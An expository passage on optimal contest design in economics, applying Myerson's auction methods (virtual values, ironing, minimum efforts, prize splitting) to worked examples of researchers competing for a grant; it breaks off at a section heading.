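# Optimal contest design with private ability and costly effort: Myerson's method and its limits

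## Contests, private ability and the designer's problem

A contest is a competition in which people try to win a prize by spending effort they cannot recover if they lose. Grant applications, architectural competitions, sales drives and exams with a fixed number of top grades are all contests. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies how much effort people put into contests and how the designer, who sets the rules, should award the prizes. She can give everything to the best entry, split the money among several contestants, draw lots, or withhold the prize from anyone below a minimum effort. Her main difficulty is that she does not know the contestants' abilities, while they know their own.

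Contests divide prize money in different ways. Netflix once offered a million dollars to the team that could beat its recommendation algorithm by 10%, while the programming site TopCoder paid two thirds of the money to the best submission and one third to the runner-up (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011, *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*). Some research funders have started using lotteries. According to *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026), the Swiss National Science Foundation may draw lots among proposals exactly on its funding line, and the British Academy now allocates one class of grants by lottery among all proposals that meet a quality threshold.

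The question of how to divide prize money goes back at least to 1902, when the English scientist Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between a first and a second prize. Galton proposed a ratio of three to one but never stated the designer's goal, which makes his answer somewhat arbitrary, as Moldovanu and Sela (2001) point out in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*. The modern treatment comes from auction theory. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out which selling procedure earns a seller the most when buyers' valuations are private. Other economists studied the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the object. A contest is an all-pay auction in which contestants bid effort instead of money, and Moldovanu and Sela used this similarity to answer Galton's question for contestants whose ability is private.

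### The model

Suppose two researchers compete for one grant. Each knows his own ability, but the other researcher and the foundation know only the distribution of ability in the population. Ability is a number θ, called the contestant's type, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The grant counts as one unit.

In general there are n contestants, whose types come independently from a known distribution F with density f. A contestant chooses an effort a, bears a cost c(a), and receives a share x of the prize. If nobody can divide the prize, x is his chance of getting it, which amounts to the same thing for people who care only about averages. His payoff is

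θx − c(a).

This notation is from Zhang (2023), *Optimal Contests with Incomplete Information and Convex Effort Costs*. The type θ is the value a contestant places on the whole prize, measured in units of effort cost. For example, a researcher with θ = 0.8 would bear an effort cost of up to 0.8 for a guaranteed grant.

That reads like a taste for the prize rather than an ability, but the two come to the same thing. Divide the payoff by θ and it becomes

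x − c(a)/θ.

Now everyone values the grant equally, and a researcher with half the ability has twice the cost for the same effort. Each contestant's θ is fixed, so dividing his payoff by it does not change which effort he prefers. Yoon (2014), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, lets contestants differ privately in both how much they value the prize and how hard they find the work, and shows that their behavior depends only on the ratio of the two. Chawla and colleagues reach the same formula by treating ability as a rate of work, so that the quality of a submission is skill times hours and *a* in the first formula stands for quality.

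If θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the cost parameter 1/θ is not uniform, so worked examples need care in translation. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, the cost parameter is uniform between ½ and 1. That describes a different population from the two researchers here, so the example's numbers do not apply to them.

### Equilibrium when ability is private

A researcher knows only the distribution of his rival's ability, so he chooses his effort to maximize his expected payoff over all the rivals he might face. A strategy assigns an effort to each type. Strategies form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium when no type expects to gain by deviating from his strategy while the others keep to theirs.

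Take the winner-take-all contest, in which the whole prize goes to the highest effort, and let the cost of effort be linear, c(a) = a. Suppose everyone follows the same plan b(θ), with abler types working harder. A contestant of type θ could copy the effort that the plan assigns to some other type z. He would then beat any one rival with probability z and all n − 1 of them with probability zⁿ⁻¹, so he would expect

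θzⁿ⁻¹ − b(z).

Pushing z up a little raises the expected prize at the rate θ(n−1)zⁿ⁻² and raises the cost at the rate b′(z). In equilibrium the two must balance exactly where he follows his own plan, at z = θ, which gives b′(θ) = (n−1)θⁿ⁻¹. A contestant of type 0 gets nothing from the prize and spends nothing. Adding up from there,

b(θ) = ((n−1)/n)θⁿ.

Substituting b′ back into the contestant's problem gives a marginal net gain from raising z of (n−1)zⁿ⁻²(θ − z). This is positive when z is below θ and negative when z is above it, so z = θ is the contestant's best choice, not just a point where the marginal gain is zero. Larionov (2024), in *Lecture # 4*, carries out the same steps for any distribution F.

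For the two researchers, the formula gives an effort of θ²/2. A researcher of type 0.8 puts in 0.32 and wins 80% of the time, for a payoff of 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. If he worked like a type 0.6, he would save 0.14 in effort but win only 60% of the time, and his payoff would drop to 0.30. If he worked like a type 1, he would be certain to win, but his effort would rise to 0.5 and his payoff would again be 0.30.

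The average of θ²/2 is 1/6, so the foundation can expect a total effort of 1/3 from the pair. The general result, an expected total of (n−1)/(n+1) from n contestants, is an exercise in the University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial 8* (2026). The expected total is ½ with three contestants and about 0.82 with ten. Although the total rises, middling contestants exert much less effort as the field grows. A contestant of type 0.5 puts in 0.125 against one rival and less than 0.001 against nine.

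This is the only equilibrium in which all contestants use the same plan. With two contestants, Amann and Leininger (1996) also rule out equilibria in which the plans differ. Moldovanu and Sela conjecture that the same holds for more than two contestants, but expect a proof to be very complex.

If cost is not linear in effort, the argument above still determines the cost each type bears, and effort follows from that cost. With c(a) = a², type 0.8 still bears a cost of 0.32, so his effort is √0.32, or about 0.57. Changing the shape of the cost function therefore changes the total effort in a winner-take-all contest but not the total cost. Most of the dispute over several prizes arises from this difference between effort and cost.

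### Searching over all possible rules

Winner-take-all is one of infinitely many possible sets of rules. The foundation could run several rounds, cap the number of entrants, sort applicants into groups, or let the size of the prize depend on the winning margin. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to solve every such game and compare the results, which nobody could do.

Myerson's argument for the revelation principle starts with any contest rules and an equilibrium under them. The designer replaces the rules with a scheme in which each contestant reports his type. She then requires the effort that type would have exerted under the old rules and awards the prize as those rules would have. In the grant example, a researcher who reports 0.8 has to put in 0.32 and gets the grant if his rival reported less. If everyone reports truthfully, each contestant exerts the same effort and has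 the same chance of winning as before. A contestant who could gain from a false report could already have gained in the original contest by playing as another type would, which is impossible in equilibrium. So anything the designer can achieve with some set of rules, she can also achieve with a scheme in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

Researchers use such direct schemes for the mathematics and then translate the best one into something realistic, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explained in its background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics. Nobody proposes to run grant competitions this way. The Academy credits the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it a few years later to games with private information. Applying the principle to contests also assumes that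 the designer sees effort exactly and can make the prize depend on it. A designer who sees only a noisy sign of effort faces a different problem.

What remains of the search is a set of conditions. Write Q(θ) for the winning chance of type θ, meaning the share of the prize he expects, averaged over his rivals' types, and C(θ) for the cost he expects to bear. A scheme is incentive compatible if no type gains by acting as another:

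θQ(θ) − C(θ) ≥ θQ(z) − C(z), for every θ and z.

Each type must also have an expected payoff of at least zero, since he can choose not to enter. If we write the inequality again with θ and z swapped and add the two, the effort costs cancel, leaving (θ − z)(Q(θ) − Q(z)) ≥ 0. The chance of winning therefore cannot fall as ability rises. A foundation that wanted to use effort to favour weaker applicants could at most give everyone the same chance, because any combination of higher chance and higher effort cost that appeals to a weak applicant appeals even more to a strong one.

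The expected share of a single prize that goes to contestants with ability above θ also cannot exceed 1 − F(θ)ⁿ, the probability that there is at least one such contestant. The chance that at least one of the two researchers is above 0.8 is 0.36, and winner-take-all gives the grant to such a researcher in exactly those cases. Winner-take-all reaches the limit at every level of ability, with Q(θ) = F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹, or Q(θ) = θ for the pair. A lottery is the opposite extreme, with Q(θ) = ½ for both.

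The designer then chooses the best winning chances between these extremes, using two tools from Myerson. The virtual value is the gain from giving a type a little more of the prize, minus the surplus this leaves to abler types. Ironing pools neighbouring types where the virtual value falls as ability rises.

### What the designer wants

The best contest depends on the designer's goal, which may be to get as much total effort as possible. Moldovanu and Sela give the example of a professor who wants the whole class to learn. Announcing one A and failing everybody else would work badly, because most students would not bother. They give the early aviation prizes as another example. Between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1929, governments, companies and individuals offered more than 50 major prizes to stimulate the young industry.

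A firm that runs a contest for an algorithm will use only one submission, so Chawla and colleagues model it as maximising the quality of the best entry and treat the losers' work as wasted. For uniform types and linear cost, Yoon finds that the expected quality of the best entry in a winner-take-all contest with n contestants is (n−1)/(2n). This is ¼ for two contestants and never exceeds ½, whereas total effort approaches 1 as n grows.

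Sometimes effort has no use in itself, and the designer aims to give the prize to the right contestants. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, call this aim matching efficiency and weigh it against the welfare of applicants for public contracts, subsidised housing and research funding. The objective can also be contestants' welfare alone. Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, study effort that sorts people but benefits nobody, which they call money burning. They maximise the value of the prize to those who receive it minus the costs that everyone bears to get it.

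*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) notes other targets, such as the number of entrants or the effort of the top few, but most of the argument concerns these four. The example of the two researchers shows how much they differ. The winner-take-all figures agree with those in Levin's *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*, where the prize is worth 2/3 to the winner on average, of which the bidders pay 1/3 and keep 1/3.

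| Goal | Winner-take-all | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1/3 | 0 |
| Best entry | 1/4 | 0 |
| Value of the grant to its recipient | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Contestants' joint payoff | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last row depends on the unit used to measure payoffs. The two ways of writing the payoff predict the same behaviour, but their sums across contestants differ. If payoffs are measured in units of the prize, as x − c(a)/θ, no contest can beat the coin toss, because the contestants share at most one prize and the toss requires no effort. If they are measured in units of effort, as θx − c(a), a contest can beat the toss by giving the prize to someone who values it far more. The literature on money burning uses the second measure.

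Four rival answers come out of these goals, combined with different assumptions about the cost of effort and about what the designer can see:

- One prize for the highest effort, often with a minimum effort. Moldovanu and Sela reach the single prize for total effort when cost is linear or concave, and Yoon does so for the best entry as well.
- Several prizes of falling size. These can draw more total effort when cost is convex, meaning that each further hour of work is harder than the last.
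- A lottery, among all contestants or only some of them. The case for it rests on contestants' welfare and on effort being wasteful.
- Equal prizes for everyone but the last. Zhang attributes this result to Igor Letina, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, who assume convex costs and no private ability.

Comparing one prize with several takes at least three contestants. With two, rewarding "everyone but the last" is the same as rewarding a single winner, and a second prize only makes the contest smaller, as Moldovanu and Sela note. If the foundation splits the grant 70 to 30 between the two researchers, each is sure of 0.3 whatever he does, and they compete only for the remaining 0.4.

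## The case for treating a contest as an auction

So far we have compared only winner-take-all with a coin toss. Myerson's method also covers every other rule, once we replace payment with effort. This works neatly when the cost of effort is linear, c(a) = a, because the contestants' total cost then equals the total effort the designer collects. For now, we assume linear cost and a designer who wants to maximize total effort.

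### From winning chances to payoffs

Write U(θ) = θQ(θ) − C(θ) for the payoff that type θ expects in equilibrium. Suppose he acts as a slightly lower type z. He gets that type's winning chance and bears that type's cost, but he values the prize at θ instead of z, so he ends up ahead of type z by (θ − z)Q(z). Incentive compatibility means that he cannot gain from this, so his own payoff must be at least U(z) + (θ − z)Q(z). Type z must not gain by acting as θ either, which limits how far apart the two payoffs can be:

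(θ − z)Q(z) ≤ U(θ) − U(z) ≤ (θ − z)Q(θ).

As z approaches θ, the two bounds close in on each other, so the payoff rises with type at the rate Q(θ). Adding up from the lowest type gives

U(θ) = U(0) + ∫₀ᶿ Q(t) dt.

This result is called payoff equivalence. The probability that each type wins and the payoff of the weakest type together determine every type's expected payoff, whatever the other rules. In the winner-take-all contest between the two researchers, Q(θ) = θ, so U(θ) = θ²/2 and type 0.8 gets 0.32. This matches the earlier figure without solving for anyone's strategy. A sealed-bid auction in which only the winner pays gives each type the same expected payoff. Each of two bidders bids half his value, so type 0.8 bids 0.40, wins 80% of the time, and again pays 0.32 on average.

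Expected effort follows by rearranging:

C(θ) = θQ(θ) − ∫₀ᶿ Q(t) dt − U(0).

The designer sets U(0) to zero because the weakest type would stay out if she offered him less, and she has no reason to offer him more. The integral is the information rent, the payoff that an able contestant keeps because he could always pass for someone less able. A contestant of type 0.8 values his chance of the grant at 0.64 and keeps half of that, 0.32, as rent.

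Zhang proves that payoff equivalence also holds for contests with convex costs. In an auction, equal winning chances bring the seller equal revenue, but in a contest they guarantee equal effort only when cost is linear.

### The virtual value

Now average the effort over all types. If the designer gives type t a little more of the prize, she raises the rent of every type above t, and those types are a share 1 − F(t) of the population. The average rent is therefore the integral of Q(t)(1 − F(t)), which is what integration by parts gives. Subtracting it from the average of θQ(θ) leaves

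average effort = ∫ Q(θ) [θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)] f(θ) dθ.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value, ψ(θ). Its first term is the extra effort that type θ would exert in return for a little more of the prize. Its second term is the rent that the designer gives up to abler types by giving type θ that extra share, per contestant of type θ. This rent is large when many contestants are above θ and few are at θ.

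For the two researchers, F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so ψ(θ) = 2θ − 1. Type 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6. Type 0.3 has a virtual value of −0.4, so giving him the grant more often would lose the foundation more effort from abler researchers than it would gain from him. The top type has nobody above him, so his virtual value is his full value, 1. As a check, averaging θ(2θ − 1) over all types gives 1/6 per researcher, the same as before.

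### The best contest when the virtual value rises with type

Summing over contestants, expected total effort is the average, over all the combinations of types that might turn up, of

ψ(θ₁)x₁ + ψ(θ₂)x₂ + … + ψ(θₙ)xₙ,

where the shares x add up to at most one. The effort costs have dropped out. For each combination of types the designer should give the whole prize to the contestant with the highest virtual value, or keep it if every virtual value is negative. She gains nothing by splitting it, because the sum is linear in the shares and any part that goes to someone else earns a lower return.

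This solution ignores the condition that the chance of winning must not fall as ability rises, so the designer still has to check it. The condition holds if ψ rises with ability, since the most able contestant then has the highest virtual value. ψ(θ) is θ minus one over the hazard rate, so it rises whenever the hazard rate does. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, lists the uniform, normal and exponential distributions among those that qualify.

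The best scheme is therefore winner-take-all with a minimum effort. The threshold type r satisfies ψ(r) = 0. A contestant of this type wins only if everyone else's type is lower, which happens with probability F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, so the most effort he would bear is rF(r)ⁿ⁻¹. Chawla and colleagues show that the designer should announce this as the minimum.

For the two researchers, r = ½ and the minimum effort is ½ × ½ = ¼. Types below ½ drop out. Types above ½ exert effort θ²/2 + 1/8, which is 1/8 more than they would without the minimum.

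| Type | Effort, no minimum | Effort, minimum ¼ | Payoff, no minimum | Payoff, minimum ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.445 | 0.320 | 0.195 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

The foundation loses the small efforts of the weaker half, which totaled 1/24, but gains 1/8 from the stronger half. Total effort therefore rises by a quarter, from 1/3 to 5/12. However, both researchers fall below the threshold a quarter of the time, and then nobody gets the grant even though both want it.

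The threshold does not need to be exact. Total effort is 0.417 at the optimum, 0.408 with a minimum effort of 0.16, which excludes types below 0.4, and 0.405 with a minimum of 0.36.

The threshold type does not depend on the number of contestants. Hartline's intuition for auctions is that the reserve price matters only when every rival is too weak to matter, and the seller then in effect faces one buyer. In a contest, though, the minimum *effort* falls as the number of contestants grows, because type ½ wins less often in a larger field. It is 1/8 with three contestants and less than 0.001 with ten. The minimum also adds less to total effort in a larger field, raising it from 0.500 to 0.531 with three contestants and by about 0.0001 with ten.

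So a designer may gain more from adding a contestant than from working out the right threshold. Three researchers with no minimum produce 0.5, while two produce 5/12 under the best possible rules. Chawla and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer. When virtual values rise with type, a seller gains more from one more bidder than from knowing the distribution of values.

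The result also applies to more elaborate formats, because the revelation principle covers every set of rules. Preliminary rounds, parallel contests and caps on entry each produce some pattern of winning chances, and none can beat this one. Moldovanu and Sela add that limiting the number of contestants never helps in a winner-take-all contest of this kind.

### If the prize must be awarded

Many designers cannot keep the prize. A foundation may have to spend its budget by the end of the year, or contestants may doubt that it would withhold the money. The prize shares must then add up to exactly one. The most able contestant still has the highest virtual value, so plain winner-take-all is best, and total effort goes back to 1/3.

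An unenforced minimum effort is worse than no minimum. Suppose the foundation announces the threshold but draws lots when neither researcher meets it. Types below ½ exert no effort, since they can still get the grant when their rival is also weak. Types above ½ work no harder than under plain winner-take-all, because the lottery leaves them the same rent. Total effort is 7/24, or about 0.29.

A designer with another use for the money should set a higher minimum effort. If keeping the grant is worth 0.2 units of effort to the foundation, it should award the grant only to types with a virtual value above 0.2. That raises the threshold type to 0.6 and the minimum effort to 0.36.

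### Contestants from different populations

When the designer knows in advance that contestants' types come from different distributions, "the highest effort wins" is no longer the best rule, even with a minimum. Suppose a junior researcher's type is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a senior researcher's between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2θ − 1 and 2θ − 2, so a junior of type 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6 and should beat any senior of type below 1.3. The foundation handicaps the senior because strong seniors are common, and each could choose to work only as hard as a weaker one. Myerson drew the same conclusion for auctions, where the best design may sell to a bidder who does not value the object most.

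### Ironing

The virtual value does not always rise with type. Suppose three quarters of researchers have types spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the remaining quarter have types spread evenly between 2 and 3. The density is ¾ below 2 and ¼ above it, so

ψ(θ) = 2θ − 7/3 below 2, and ψ(θ) = 2θ − 3 above 2.

The virtual value rises to 1.67 just below an ability of 2 and then drops to 1, because the density of types falls to a third of its previous level while the share of abler types who collect rent is still a quarter. If the foundation compared types only by virtual value, it would rather give the grant to a researcher of ability 1.95 than to one of ability 2.05. It cannot do that, because the abler researcher would act as the weaker one.

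Ironing finds the best compromise. Hartline explains it with a curve that, for contests, can be understood by considering a designer who offers a single contestant the prize for a fixed amount of effort.

1. Let q be the share of types who would accept the offer. To get a share q to accept, the designer can demand an effort equal to the value of the weakest type in that share. Her expected effort R(q) is q times that value.
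2. The slope of R at any point is the virtual value of the type at the margin. Where the virtual value falls as type rises, R bends the wrong way and has a dip.
3. Stretch a straight line over each dip, so that the curve becomes the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below R.
4. Use the slope of the new curve as the virtual value. It is constant along the straight stretch, so all the types there tie, and the designer splits ties evenly.

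This loses nothing, because any winning chance that rises with type is a mixture of such offers at different levels of effort. Expected effort is therefore a weighted average of heights on the curve R. Raising the curve can only raise that average, so the new curve gives an upper limit on expected effort in any contest. A contest reaches this limit if the winning chance is constant across each straight stretch of the new curve, which splitting ties evenly ensures.

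In the example, the pool runs from a type a < 2 to a type b > 2. The virtual values at the two ends must be equal, which gives b = a + 1/3. They must also equal the average virtual value inside the pool, which gives ¾(2 − a)² = ¼(b − 2)². The solution is a ≈ 1.88 and b ≈ 2.21, with a common virtual value of 1.42. About 14% of researchers fall in the pool.

With two researchers, everyone in the pool exerts an effort of 1.09 and wins 73% of the time. A type just below the pool exerts 0.96, and a type just above it exerts 1.25. The foundation can achieve this by treating all efforts from 1.09 up to 1.25 as tied and drawing lots. It should also set a minimum effort of about 0.15, which keeps out types below 1.17.

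The minimum effort and ironing add very little in this example. Plain winner-take-all yields a total effort of 1.458, the minimum effort raises it to 1.460, and ironing raises it to 1.461. Ironing adds less than a tenth of one percent, though pooling would be more valuable if the virtual value fell more steeply or over a longer stretch.

### Prizes fixed in advance

Most real contests announce a first prize, and perhaps a second and a third, and award them by rank without treating ranges of effort as ties. With linear cost, Moldovanu and Sela's argument for a single first prize holds for any distribution of ability.

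*Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2010) gives a short proof. Total effort is a weighted sum of the prizes. The weight on the first prize is the expected ability of the second-ablest contestant. The weight on the second prize is twice the expected ability of the third-ablest minus the expected ability of the second-ablest. Since the third-ablest is never abler than the second-ablest, the second weight cannot exceed the first, and a similar comparison works for every lower prize.

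With three researchers whose abilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected abilities are ¾, ½ and ¼. The first prize has a weight of ½ and the second has a weight of zero. A second prize makes the weaker researchers work harder, but the strongest ease off by just as much because they lose less by coming second. If the foundation splits its grant equally between first and second place, total effort falls from ½ to ¼.

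In Moldovanu and Sela's own example, with three contestants and a cost parameter uniform between ½ and 1, two equal prizes reduce total effort by about 15%, from 1.36 to 1.16. The loss is smaller because the contestants there are closer in ability.

A single prize is best for every distribution, even those for which ironing calls for pooling. A second prize is an imprecise way to pool because it moves money to the runner-up at every level of ability, not just in the range where the virtual value falls.

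A single prize is also best when cost is concave, meaning that each further unit of effort is easier than the last. It concentrates the cost on the ablest contestants, and with concave cost, those who already bear the most produce the most extra effort per extra unit of cost. If c(a) = √a, for example, effort is the square of the cost borne. Three researchers then produce 0.190 in total for a single prize and 0.031 for two equal ones, so splitting the grant reduces total effort by five sixths, compared with half when cost is linear. Convex cost weakens the case for a single prize.

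The prize itself may also have diminishing returns, so that each contestant gains less from the second half of it than from the first. *Endogenous contest success functions* (Polishchuk and Tonis, 2011) studies this case with an official who divides a resource among competing bidders according to their virtual values. If a share z is worth 2θ√z to type θ, each contestant's share is proportional to the square of his virtual value. Researchers of types 0.8 and 0.6 have virtual values of 0.6 and 0.2, so they get 90% and 10% of the grant. Types with a negative virtual value still get nothing.

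Their main result is that the official can always run the best scheme as a contest, in which people put in their outlays and a formula turns the outlays into shares. The key step is to replace a payment that depends on rivals' reports with its average. Each contestant's payment then depends only on his own type, so he can choose it up front, like effort. For the replacement to make no difference to the contestants or the official, payments must enter both sides' objectives linearly, so that both care only about averages. Zhang credits *Endogenous contest success functions* and similar work with showing that contests with linear cost are mathematically the same problem as auctions with risk-neutral bidders.

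### What an auctioneer can do and a contest designer cannot

An auctioneer can charge only the winner, while contestants spend their effort before anyone knows who won. By payoff equivalence, this doesn't change expected total effort when cost is linear, but it does change what people need to know. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the larger of the second-highest bid and a reserve price of ½, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Myerson notes that bidders in his auction would still bid honestly even if the seller had the distribution of values wrong. A contestant has no strategy that is best whatever his rivals do. The researcher of type 0.8 exerts 0.445 because he believes he has one rival, whose type is uniform. If he is wrong about the number of rivals or the distribution of their types, he works too much or too little. The designer needs the same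 information to work out the minimum effort, whereas the auctioneer can use a reserve of ½ for any number of bidders.

An auctioneer also collects money. Moldovanu and Sela state that, with linear cost, one prize combined with the best entry fee brings in at least as much revenue as any other feasible scheme. This restates the minimum-effort result, but it depends on the designer counting the fee as revenue. Suppose money and effort are interchangeable and the foundation charges a fee of ¼ instead of requiring an effort of ¼. The same types enter, but they exert only θ²/2 − 1/8. On average, the foundation collects ¼ in fees and 1/6 in effort, which add up to 5/12. If it cares only about research effort, it gets half of the 1/3 it would have received with neither a fee nor a minimum.

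Entry fees can raise much more effort if the designer uses them to fund a larger prize. Take researchers who value the grant equally and differ only in ability. To keep out types below ½, the foundation must charge half the grant, because type ½ wins half the time. It could then offer a grant four times as large and charge an entry fee of twice the original grant. If one researcher enters, the fee covers half the prize, and if both enter, the fees cover all of it. On average, the foundation still spends one original grant, but total effort is 2/3 instead of 1/3. However, each researcher must pay twice the original grant before starting work, and few applicants for research money could do that.

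Refunds are a third tool. Myerson's best auction never needs them when bidders' types are independent, and neither does a contest, because Q never falls as type rises and so the formula for effort is never negative. This is a large part of why the auction result carries over so well. It stops carrying over when types are correlated, because the best auction may then have to pay bidders. In one of Myerson's examples, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100, and their values match two thirds of the time. The best auction charges a bidder who reports 10 a penalty of 30 if the other reports 100, and pays him if the other also reports 10. A bidder who really values the object at 10 loses nothing on average from this side bet. One who values it at 100 is more likely to face the penalty if he reports 10, which deters him from lying. The seller earns 70 on average, the full expected value of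 the object to whichever bidder values it more.

If the seller may never pay the bidders, the best he can do is 66⅔. A contest designer is in that position, since she cannot hand effort back. She can still reach 66⅔ by requiring that much effort and choosing the winner at random from those who provide it. Correlation is likely in practice, for instance if a good year for one laboratory in a field tends to be a good year for the others.

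### Punishing the worst performer

A designer who cannot pay refunds or collect fees may still be able to punish contestants. Moldovanu and colleagues study contests with negative prizes, such as relegation in a football league or dismissal from a firm. They first assume that contestants cannot leave and that the designer has a single fixed budget for both rewards and punishments.

If a punishment costs the designer as much as a reward of the same size, the better choice depends on the distribution of ability. With uniform types the two work equally well. When the density of types rises with ability, punishing the last contestant is better, because even strong contestants have to work to avoid finishing last when the others are probably strong too. With three contestants and F(θ) = θ², for example, a unit spent on the first prize brings in 0.69 units of effort, and a unit spent on punishing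 the last contestant brings in 0.91. When able contestants are rare, rewarding the best is better, provided that the hazard rate rises with ability.

If the designer loses nothing by punishing, she should always do it, and with no limit on the size of the punishment she can extract as much effort as she likes. When each punishment has a fixed size and types are uniformly distributed, she should punish half the contestants. She should punish fewer than half when able contestants are common, because punishing most of the field discourages people who might be punished even if they work hard.

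Most contestants can stay out, however, and unlimited punishment would give the weaker types negative payoffs. Moldovanu and colleagues find that some punishment still helps because, like a minimum effort, it keeps out the weakest types. In their example of two contestants with uniform types, the best punishment for the loser is 0.16 of the prize, and a contestant who enters alone gets the prize minus that amount. Total effort is about 0.36, which is more than the 1/3 from plain winner-take-all but well below the 5/12 from a minimum effort. Punishment could not have raised total effort above 5/12, because it brings in no money to enlarge the winner's prize and every type must still expect at least zero. Moldovanu and colleagues add that an entry fee that keeps out the same types does better than such a punishment, as long as the designer can collect it. European sports leagues punish their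 worst teams with relegation, while American leagues charge new teams a franchise fee.

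## The case for designing around the best entry

A designer who uses only the best entry loses a quarter of the total effort that winner-take-all draws from the two researchers. Chawla and colleagues rework Myerson's analysis for this designer. They keep cost linear and treat a contestant's effort as the quality of his entry.

### A virtual value for the best entry

Payoff equivalence still determines how hard each type works: b(θ) = θQ(θ) − ∫₀ᶿ Q(t) dt. What changes is how much that effort counts. If the rules treat all contestants alike, an abler contestant never works less than a weaker one, so the best entry comes from the ablest. A contestant of type θ is the ablest of n with probability F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹, which gives

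expected best entry = n ∫ b(θ) F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹ f(θ) dθ.

Suppose the designer gives type θ a little more of the prize. He works harder in proportion to θ, but the extra effort matters only if he is the ablest, so the gain is θF(θ)ⁿ⁻¹. Every abler type now keeps more rent and works a little less. That loss matters only when one of those abler types has the best entry, which happens with probability 1 − F(θ)ⁿ, or (1 − F(θ)ⁿ)/n for each contestant. Dividing by the density of type θ and subtracting gives the virtual value for the best entry:

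ψₙ(θ) = θF(θ)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − F(θ)ⁿ)/(n f(θ)).

The designer should give the prize to the contestant with the highest ψₙ and keep it if every ψₙ is negative. With a single contestant, the formula reduces to Myerson's.

Myerson's virtual value does not depend on the number of contestants because his designer values a unit of effort the same whoever else competes. When the designer values only the best entry, a contestant's effort counts only if nobody does better, which becomes less likely as the field grows. With uniform types, type 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6 for total effort. For the best entry, it is 0.46 with two contestants and 0.02 with ten.

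Winner-take-all with a minimum effort remains the best contest of this kind whenever the hazard rate rises with ability. ψₙ may fall with ability among the weakest types, but Chawla and colleagues prove that it rises wherever it is positive, and the designer excludes the types for which it is not. In their example of two contestants with exponentially distributed types, ψ₂ falls until type 0.24 and stays negative until type 1.21. The best minimum effort is 0.85, compared with 0.63 when the goal is total effort.

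### The uniform case

With uniform types, F(θ) = θ and the formula becomes

ψₙ(θ) = ((n+1)θⁿ − 1)/n.

The threshold type θ satisfies θⁿ = 1/(n+1), so the minimum effort, θ·θⁿ⁻¹, is also 1/(n+1). With this minimum, the expected best entry is n/(2(n+1)), compared with (n−1)/(2n) without one.

For the two researchers, the minimum is 1/3, which only a researcher with ability of at least 0.58 will meet. The best entry rises from 1/4 to 1/3 on average, but a third of the time neither researcher qualifies and nobody gets the grant.

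| Minimum effort | Total effort | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 (best for total effort) | 0.417 | 0.328 |
| 1/3 (best for the best entry) | 0.410 | 0.333 |

The two goals call for different minimums, but a designer who uses the one suited to the other goal loses less than 2%. Having a minimum at all matters much more when there are few contestants. With ten, it raises the best entry only from 0.450 to 0.455.

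Splitting the prize lowers the expected best entry much more. Chawla and colleagues prove that among prizes fixed in advance by rank, a single first prize gives the highest expected best entry for every distribution of ability. For example, if three researchers have uniformly distributed abilities and the prize follows TopCoder's two-to-one split between winner and runner-up, a researcher of ability θ exerts effort θ²/3 and the best entry averages 0.2. With a single prize, it averages 0.333.

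### How much effort the losers waste

Chawla and colleagues also show that when the highest effort wins, with or without a minimum, expected total effort is at most twice the expected best entry, which limits the effort wasted on losing entries. Their proof compares the effort in the best entry with the effort in all the others.

1. By payoff equivalence, a contestant's effort is g(θ)F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹. Here g(θ) is what a bidder of type θ would pay on average, if he won, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price. An abler winner never pays less, so g never falls as θ rises.
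2. Write t for F(θ), the contestant's rank in the population. His effort goes into the best entry with probability tⁿ⁻¹ and is wasted otherwise. The best entry minus the waste is therefore n times the integral of g·tⁿ⁻¹(2tⁿ⁻¹ − 1) over t from 0 to 1.
3. Without g, the integral is 2/(2n−1) − 1/n, which is positive.
4. The expression is negative for low t and positive for high t. Since g never falls, it gives at least as much weight to the positive part as to the negative part, and the integral stays positive.

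So the waste is smaller than the best entry. The bound of two cannot be lowered, because with uniform types and many contestants, total effort approaches 1 while the best entry approaches ½.

This bound lets us compare the contest with ordinary procurement, in which the firm invites bids, hires whoever promises the highest quality, and only that bidder does any work. If bidders of each ability have the same chance of winning as in the contest, payoff equivalence makes the expected quality equal to the contest's total effort. The firm would get 5/12 from the two researchers under the best procurement rules, compared with 1/3 from the best contest.

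When Myerson's virtual value rises with ability, the best procurement rule is to choose the highest bid that meets a reserve price, so a contest with a suitable minimum effort gets at least half as much. For other distributions, a single reserve price may lose up to half of what the best auction would earn, so the bound for a contest with a minimum effort falls to a quarter. A designer who does not know the distribution, and so sets no minimum, gets at least (n−1)/(2n) of the best procurement result with n contestants if the virtual value rises with ability. That is a quarter with two contestants and 45% with ten.

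These are worst cases, and the comparison favors procurement because it assumes the firm can write down the quality it wants and hold the winner to it. Chawla and colleagues call this benchmark an idealized model in the 2019 version of their paper. A firm that could specify its new algorithm that precisely would have less reason to run a contest.

### Forbidden ranges of quality

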